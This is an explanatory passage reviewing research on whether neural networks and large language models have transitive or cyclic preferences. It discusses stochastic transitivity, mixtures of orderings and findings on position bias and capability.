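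The networks could see both objects, so how much each colour and shape counted could have depended on the pair. Nothing in the training required consistent choices between objects. Brown and Young used three-quarters of the pairs to give each object one score per network. Even so, these scores correctly predicted which object the network would reach more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, compared with about half for guessing.

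After the second round of training, the networks also still valued colours and shapes from the first, even ones that the second goal lacked. If both goals shared a feature, its value rose, and the new feature gained less value than it otherwise would have.

Brown and Young modelled each object's score as a sum of values for its colour and shape. This model, with 57 parameters shared by all 298 networks in their full dataset, predicted the networks' choices from their training histories better than any alternative they tried. One alternative let features interact, but it also left out how training on one feature can affect another's value, so its poorer fit isn't clear evidence against interactions.

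If we treat each feature as a drive, these networks behave roughly like agents with several drives and fixed weights. Training changes the weights, but they stay nearly constant during the test. The match is only rough because the scores mispredicted one pair in ten. Some of those pairs were probably close to ties, but in others a feature's value may have depended on the alternative. Brown and Young measured how well a single score predicts choices and didn't count cycles. An agent that took majority votes among its drives would also make many choices that fit a single ranking.

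The experiment used one type of network, one training method and one kind of task. Its objects also varied only in colour and shape, so it may provide little evidence about goals that don't break down into such simple features.

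## Language models tested for cycles

Researchers have counted cycles in large language models by asking them which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a car should hit, or which of two tasks they would rather do. The models often give a different answer when asked the same question again, so some cycles would appear even if every choice were based on one fixed set of scores.

### Cycles by accident

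An agent that flips a coin for each of three pairs produces a cycle a quarter of the time. An agent with real preferences still produces cycles, but less often. Suppose the household robot, with its equally weighted totals of 4 for X, 5 for Y and 6 for Z, chooses by the Bradley–Terry curve. If a tester asks about each pair once, the three answers form a cycle 12.7% of the time.

Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer removes most of these accidental cycles, lowering the rate to 2.6%. The direction of the cycles also helps distinguish accidental cycles from real ones, as it did with May's students, because single answers drawn from the Bradley–Terry curve form the two possible cycles equally often.

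Strong stochastic transitivity is a more sensitive check. If an agent picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it must pick A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices.

An agent that adds independent noise to fixed scores always meets this condition if the noise has the same distribution for every option. Its chance of picking A over B depends only on the gap S(A) − S(B), and a larger gap never lowers that chance. If A scores at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is at least as large as either. The agent is therefore at least as likely to pick A over C as it is to pick A over B or B over C. This holds for any number of drives, because the agent sums them before adding the noise.

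Strong stochastic transitivity can fail when some options' scores are noisier than others. Suppose the robot can judge Y and Z fairly precisely but is very unsure how well X, slow vacuuming, will go. Its scores for X, Y and Z still average 4, 5 and 6, but each varies along a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 3 for X and 0.5 for Y and Z. The robot picks Z over Y 92% of the time, Y over X 63% and Z over X 74%. Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to pick Z over X at least 92% of the time, so the robot violates it. Yet its majority choices follow the order of the average scores, Z, Y, X, so they don't form a cycle.

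*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) fitted a model of this kind to language models' choices, giving each option its own average and amount of noise. A cycle in the true majorities would rule out this model, because with independent bell-curve noise the option with the higher average always wins more than half the time. Violations of strong stochastic transitivity are easier to find than cycles, but they are weaker evidence because they don't rule out the model.

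### Jokes, pedestrians, cities and isotopes

Chawla and colleagues looked for such violations in seven open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. The models had between 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each one compared all 1,225 pairs from four sets of 50 items:

- Jokes, where the model chose the funnier one.
- Pedestrians from the Moral Machine, a survey about self-driving cars, where the model chose who should be sacrificed.
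- US cities, where it chose the one with the larger population.
- Radioactive isotopes, where it chose the one with the longer half-life.

Language models can favour whichever option comes first, or react to small changes in wording. Chawla and colleagues therefore showed each model every pair in both orders and with four versions of the instructions, some of which gave the model a role, such as professional comedian. They labelled the options with random letters and sampled several answers in each condition.

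They then ranked the items by how often each one won. For every three items, taken in ranked order, they measured how far the frequency of choosing the first over the third fell below the larger of two other frequencies, first over second and second over third. The average shortfall is zero for an agent that meets strong stochastic transitivity exactly, but a limited number of samples will produce some shortfall by chance. To estimate how much, they simulated 1,000 datasets from a model in which the chance of choosing one item over another depends only on the gap between their overall win rates.

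The real shortfalls were significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly all combinations of model and task. They remained significant when the researchers analysed each combination of wording and order separately, so pooling different prompts can't have created them. Some violations were full cycles. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

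Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering with independent, identically distributed noise can explain the choices. This seems broadly right, though their simulation approximates scores with win rates, which works best when the scores are close together. A single ordering with uneven noise, like that of the robot that was unsure about slow vacuuming, might still explain the choices. They also acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several orderings from noise that is correlated across comparisons.

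### Drawing one drive at a time

Their preferred explanation is that a model has several orderings and uses one for each answer. The household robot would work this way if it drew one drive at random for each choice and followed only that drive.

| Pair | Clean floors | Quiet | Battery | Equal chances | Clean floors 60%, others 20% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | X | Y | Y | Y, 67% | X, 60% |
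| Y against Z | Z | Y | Z | Z, 67% | Z, 80% |
| Z against X | X | X | Z | X, 67% | X, 80% |

If the robot is equally likely to draw each drive, the frequencies of its answers reproduce its majority cycle. If a tester asks each question once, the answers form a cycle a third of the time. They would never form a cycle if the robot drew one drive and kept it for all three questions.

When the clean-floors drive has a 60% chance of determining each choice, the robot's majority choices follow that drive's order of X, Z, Y, without a cycle. The robot still violates strong stochastic transitivity. It picks X over Z and Z over Y 80% of the time each, so it would have to pick X over Y at least 80% of the time, but it does so only 60% of the time. Choice frequencies can therefore show a mixture of orderings even when there is no cycle.

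Chawla and colleagues fitted a model with up to five such orderings, which they call components. For each comparison, the model selects a component at random, with some more likely than others. It then either flips a coin or chooses by applying the Bradley–Terry curve to that component's scores. The coin flip allows for cases in which a language model picks arbitrarily instead of judging.

They summarize each fit with an *effective component count*, which accounts for the components' weights. Two equally likely components count as 2, while a 90–10 split counts as about 1.4.

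| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

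An asterisk marks a fit that didn't converge properly, so those four counts are less reliable. Counts near 5 also call for caution because the method allowed at most five components. In trials on artificial data, it recovered up to four components well but was less accurate with five. DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 on moral dilemmas is therefore better read as "several" than as exactly five.

Chawla and colleagues checked that the extra components weren't just fitting noise by hiding all the answers for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicting them from the rest. In most cases the mixture did at least as well as a single ordering. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. Four of the seven models had counts above 2 on city populations, so a high count doesn't guarantee that the extra orderings improve prediction much.

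### From orderings to drives

The number of orderings probably doesn't show how many drives a model has. In the factual tasks, a model asked which city is larger has only one criterion to apply, yet OLMo 3 received a count of 4.86.

Denver was the 19th largest city in the country, but DeepSeek-R1's dominant component ranked it 41st among the 50 cities. Two other components, with weights of 29% and 12%, ranked it third, nearly level with New York. Triples that included Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity 13.8% of the time, compared with an average of 5.7%. Qwen 2.5 made a similar mistake about Louisville. These results suggest that the models make persistent errors about particular items, which Chawla and colleagues call "structured confusion", rather than that DeepSeek-R1 has one drive that favours Denver and another that opposes it.

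For moral dilemmas and jokes, they interpret the components as different systems of value. Language models learn from text by millions of people who disagree, and then from feedback by many annotators who may also disagree, so a model might well absorb several points of view. They call this a "parliament of thoughts".

The human data give some support to reading the components as values. When Chawla and colleagues fitted the same model to people's answers to the Moral Machine, the largest component, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favored doctors, executives and others of high status over them. Both are recognizable moral outlooks, and the data came from many people. But the components of Gemma 3 12B matched neither outlook and were hard to interpret. The fitting method yields components for factual questions as well as moral ones, and it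 can't show whether a component is a value or confusion. Chawla and colleagues say that independent evidence, such as an analysis of the models' reasoning or internal activations, would strengthen their case.

A count of one does not show that a system has a single drive, either. The robot with totals of 4, 5 and 6 that chooses by the Bradley–Terry curve has three drives, but it is a one-component model. With enough data, the method should give both this robot and its single-drive twin a count of 1.00.

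Gemma 4 31B had a count of 1.00 on moral dilemmas, meaning that its choices fit a single ordering. Under that ordering, it saved children and pregnant women and sacrificed executives and criminals. The pedestrians in the dilemmas differed in age, sex, profession, social status and whether they were crossing legally. The fit shows only the order, so Gemma 4 could have reached it by giving each of these features a fixed weight and adding the weights, or in some other way.

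A model can also have a single component because it has little knowledge of the subject. OLMo 3, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 each had one component for half-lives, and Chawla and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge may default to one uninformative ranking. If so, models with partial knowledge would produce more orderings than models with full knowledge or none.

Even when the mixture model finds only one ordering, that ordering plus noise may not fit the choices well. Gemma 4's choices on the moral dilemmas violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than chance, and the mixture model found no second ordering to account for this. The average shortfall was larger than in the simulations in all eight conditions, by about 3 percentage points in the typical one. The cause could be uneven noise or weights that depend on which two pedestrians Gemma 4 is comparing.

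### A test that most mixtures fail

Wasson and colleagues tested more directly whether language models' moral choices fit a mixture of orderings. They gave five models pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing, such as a boy throwing rocks at cows or a runner taking a shortcut to win a marathon, and asked which was morally worse. Each sentence described a violation of one of seven principles, including fairness, loyalty and physical care, which gave 21 pairs of principles to compare. They used six sets of descriptions, ranging from more to less severe, and presented each set in both orders, which produced 60 sets of choices across the five models.

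Wasson and colleagues read the models' choice probabilities directly instead of estimating frequencies by repeating each question. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or symbol before it produces one, so they recorded the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the first part of the answer. This removes sampling error, but it required switching off the models' reasoning, and models that reason before answering may choose differently.

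| Condition | Choice sets that met it, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Majorities follow one ordering | 36 |
| Every choice follows one ordering at least 90% of the time | 8 |
| Probabilities fit some mixture of orderings | 13 |

Thirty-six sets out of 60 is far more than chance would give. Seven principles allow about 2.1 million patterns of majority preference, of which only 5,040, or 0.24%, are orderings. Still, 24 sets contained cyclic majorities that sampling error can't explain. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent model, with one majority ordering in 10 of its 12 sets.

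The low figure for mixtures is evidence against the parliament of thoughts. At least 23 of the sets with a single majority ordering didn't fit any mixture. The condition also applies to every model in which each option has one randomly varying score, even if some scores vary more than others, so uneven noise can't explain the 47 sets that failed it.

The test is strict, however. An agent that picks A over B 99% of the time and B over C 99% of the time must pick A over C at least 98% of the time to fit a mixture of orderings. At 97% it fails, although a mixture would still describe it very well. Chawla and colleagues asked whether several orderings predict better than one, while Wasson and colleagues asked whether any mixture of orderings fits exactly. A mixture could pass the first test and fail the second, and the two studies used different models and questions, so they don't contradict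 each other. Together they suggest that a mixture is at best an approximation.

In 26 of 30 cases, swapping the order of the two descriptions changed the model's ranking of the principles or whether it had a ranking at all. In one set, Grok ranked physical care as the most serious concern in one order and second to last in the other. An agent whose answer depends on which option comes first may appear to have two value systems when it is only responding to the order.

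Averaging hides much of this. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models fitted both a single majority ordering and a mixture. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking did not match the ranking in any individual set. An average of mixtures is also a mixture, so averaging can create a good fit to a mixture but cannot destroy one.

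Averaging choice rates across conditions can create a cycle even when neither condition contains one. In one example, an agent in the first condition chooses X over Y 90% of the time, Y over Z 60% and X over Z 90%, which gives the order X, Y, Z. In the second condition, the same rates are 20%, 90% and 0%, which gives Y, Z, X. The averages are 55%, 75% and 45%, so X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X.

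### Fewer cycles in more capable models

Mazeika and colleagues reported much lower rates of cycles. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They typically asked each question ten times and combined the answers from both orders of the two options. They then checked randomly sampled triples of outcomes for cycles. The rate fell sharply as models became more capable and was below 1% for the largest.

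A majority vote among three independent drives would produce cycles in about 5.6% of random triples, so a rate below 1% counts against such a vote. A fixed weighted sum of any number of drives would produce a rate this low if there were little noise. A threshold rule could also do so, since it produces cycles in only 0.4% of random triples when the threshold is a tenth of the range.

Mazeika and colleagues also gave a model one outcome at a time, recorded its internal activations, and estimated the outcome's utility as a weighted sum of those activations. The estimates predicted the model's choices better in larger models. Since the model saw each outcome without the alternative, this is some evidence that larger models compute something like a score for each option. But it doesn't show how many drives contribute to that score, because an activation isn't a drive, and a weighted sum of many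 activations could reflect one drive or dozens.

All these choices were hypothetical, but in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out, or at least begin, whichever task they chose. In one experiment the models chose between questions to answer, most of them from the website Quora. In another they chose between pieces of professional work from OpenAI's GDPval benchmark.

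On the Quora-style questions, more capable models again had fewer cycles. The correlation between a model's score on a capability index and the logarithm of its cycle rate was −0.67, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The trend was in the same direction when Wang and colleagues replaced the index with six other measures of capability, including release date.

Part of this trend comes from position bias. If a model always takes the first option and the order is random, its choices between the options are random, and a quarter of its triples will form cycles. Some models came close to this. For Llama 3.3 70B, being listed first multiplied an option's odds of being chosen by 257 on the professional tasks. Models that reason before answering had much smaller biases on average.

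Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models that had strong position biases. For the Quora-style questions, the correlation weakened to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer significant. For the professional tasks, the correlation was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. They consider the unfiltered figures more representative because a model with cyclic preferences is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for measuring coherence, but the filtered figures matter more here because a habit of picking the first option is not evidence of how many drives a model has.

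### Stronger preferences and the same number of drives

Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that more capable models have fewer drives. Wang and colleagues also found that preferences became stronger with capability, meaning that the fitted chance of choosing one option over another was further from 50%. Stronger preferences alone would reduce accidental cycles. We can see how much by widening the gaps between the household robot's totals and keeping everything else the same.

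| Gaps between totals | Average distance from 50% | Chance of a cycle, asking once |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 16 points | 20.8% |
| Original | 28 points | 12.7% |
| Twice as large | 41 points | 2.8% |
| Four times as large | 49 points | 0.06% |

The robot has three drives in every row. Its cycles almost disappear because it makes fewer mistakes in applying its total, and a more capable model could improve in the same way. The model might read the options more carefully, recall the relevant facts more reliably or be less affected by the order of the options.

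Capable models might also have learned to combine their drives differently, for instance by giving each option a score instead of comparing options in a way that depends on the pair. This too would remove cycles without removing a drive. A third possibility is that capable models do have fewer drives, but the trend gives no reason to favour this explanation over the others.

A further analysis by Wang and colleagues suggests that the models respond to many features of a question at once. They labelled 514 questions on 15 features and estimated how much each feature raised or lowered the chance that a model would choose a question, with the other features held constant. They reported the effects on the Elo scale, which is used in chess ratings. Averaged over the models, a high potential for a helpful answer added 204 points. A high chance that an honest answer would be unwelcome to the person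 asking subtracted 310, and explicit obscenity subtracted 463.

These effects add up, so a question with high potential for a helpful answer but also a high chance of an unwelcome truth would score 204 − 310 = −106 relative to an otherwise identical question that was low on both. A model with these average effects would choose it over that question about 35% of the time. Each fitted score is a fixed weighted sum of 15 features, so the scores can't produce a cycle. The features are the researchers' labels and may not correspond to separate drives inside a model, but the results show that a model can have few cycles even when many considerations affect its choices.

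In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between outcomes in four areas, including animals and public policy. The choices passed their checks for transitivity, and a single utility fitted for each model and area predicted 94.4% of new choices on average. But according to Wang and colleagues' summary, the study found no reliable improvement in the models' work when it used their preferences as incentives. A consistent ranking can therefore describe a model's answers to a questionnaire without describing anything that drives its behaviour elsewhere, which is a reason to be careful about inferring even one drive from it.

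### Options that are close together

The low rates also depend on which options the researchers compared. If a list includes both saving a child's life and receiving a parrot, most random triples from it will contain options that differ greatly in value, and an agent can rank those correctly by almost any rule. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) points out that people's violations of transitivity concentrate among options of nearly equal value.

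*Incoherent Values?* (2026) tests language models on 100 "ladders", each varying an outcome in seven deliberately close steps. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder, they were consistent about which direction was better. The study then had them compare each step with unrelated statements. A model that prefers a higher step to a lower one should be at least as willing to choose the higher step over any given statement, but the models often broke this pattern.

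An agent that adds equal noise to fixed scores would break it only through sampling error, because a higher score raises an option's chances against every rival. The failures could therefore have the same causes as violations of strong stochastic transitivity, including uneven noise and weights that depend on the pair. They don't show how many drives a model has, but they do show that a model can look consistent within one kind of comparison and not across kinds.

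Cycles are also more common when models judge long answers to the same question, which tend to resemble each other more than unrelated options do. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) asked three models which of two answers people would prefer. They asked each question three times, with output randomness set to zero, and took the majority verdict. GPT-4o's verdicts were cyclic in 4.7% of cases, Llama 4's in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5's in 15.3%.

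These rates aren't directly comparable with the others. Jahan and colleagues set aside triples in which one answer had already beaten both of the others, since no cycle was then possible. Coin flips would produce cycles in at least a third of the remaining triples, compared with a quarter of all triples. All three models produced cycles much less often than that, but none came close to the rate below 1% that Mazeika and colleagues found for the largest models.

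Jahan and colleagues also built a much simpler judge. It grades each answer on nine qualities, such as completeness, coherence and factual accuracy, multiplies each grade by a fixed weight and adds the results. Because it compares answers by these totals, it can never produce a cycle. It agreed with people's preferences 68% of the time, compared with 69% for GPT-4o.
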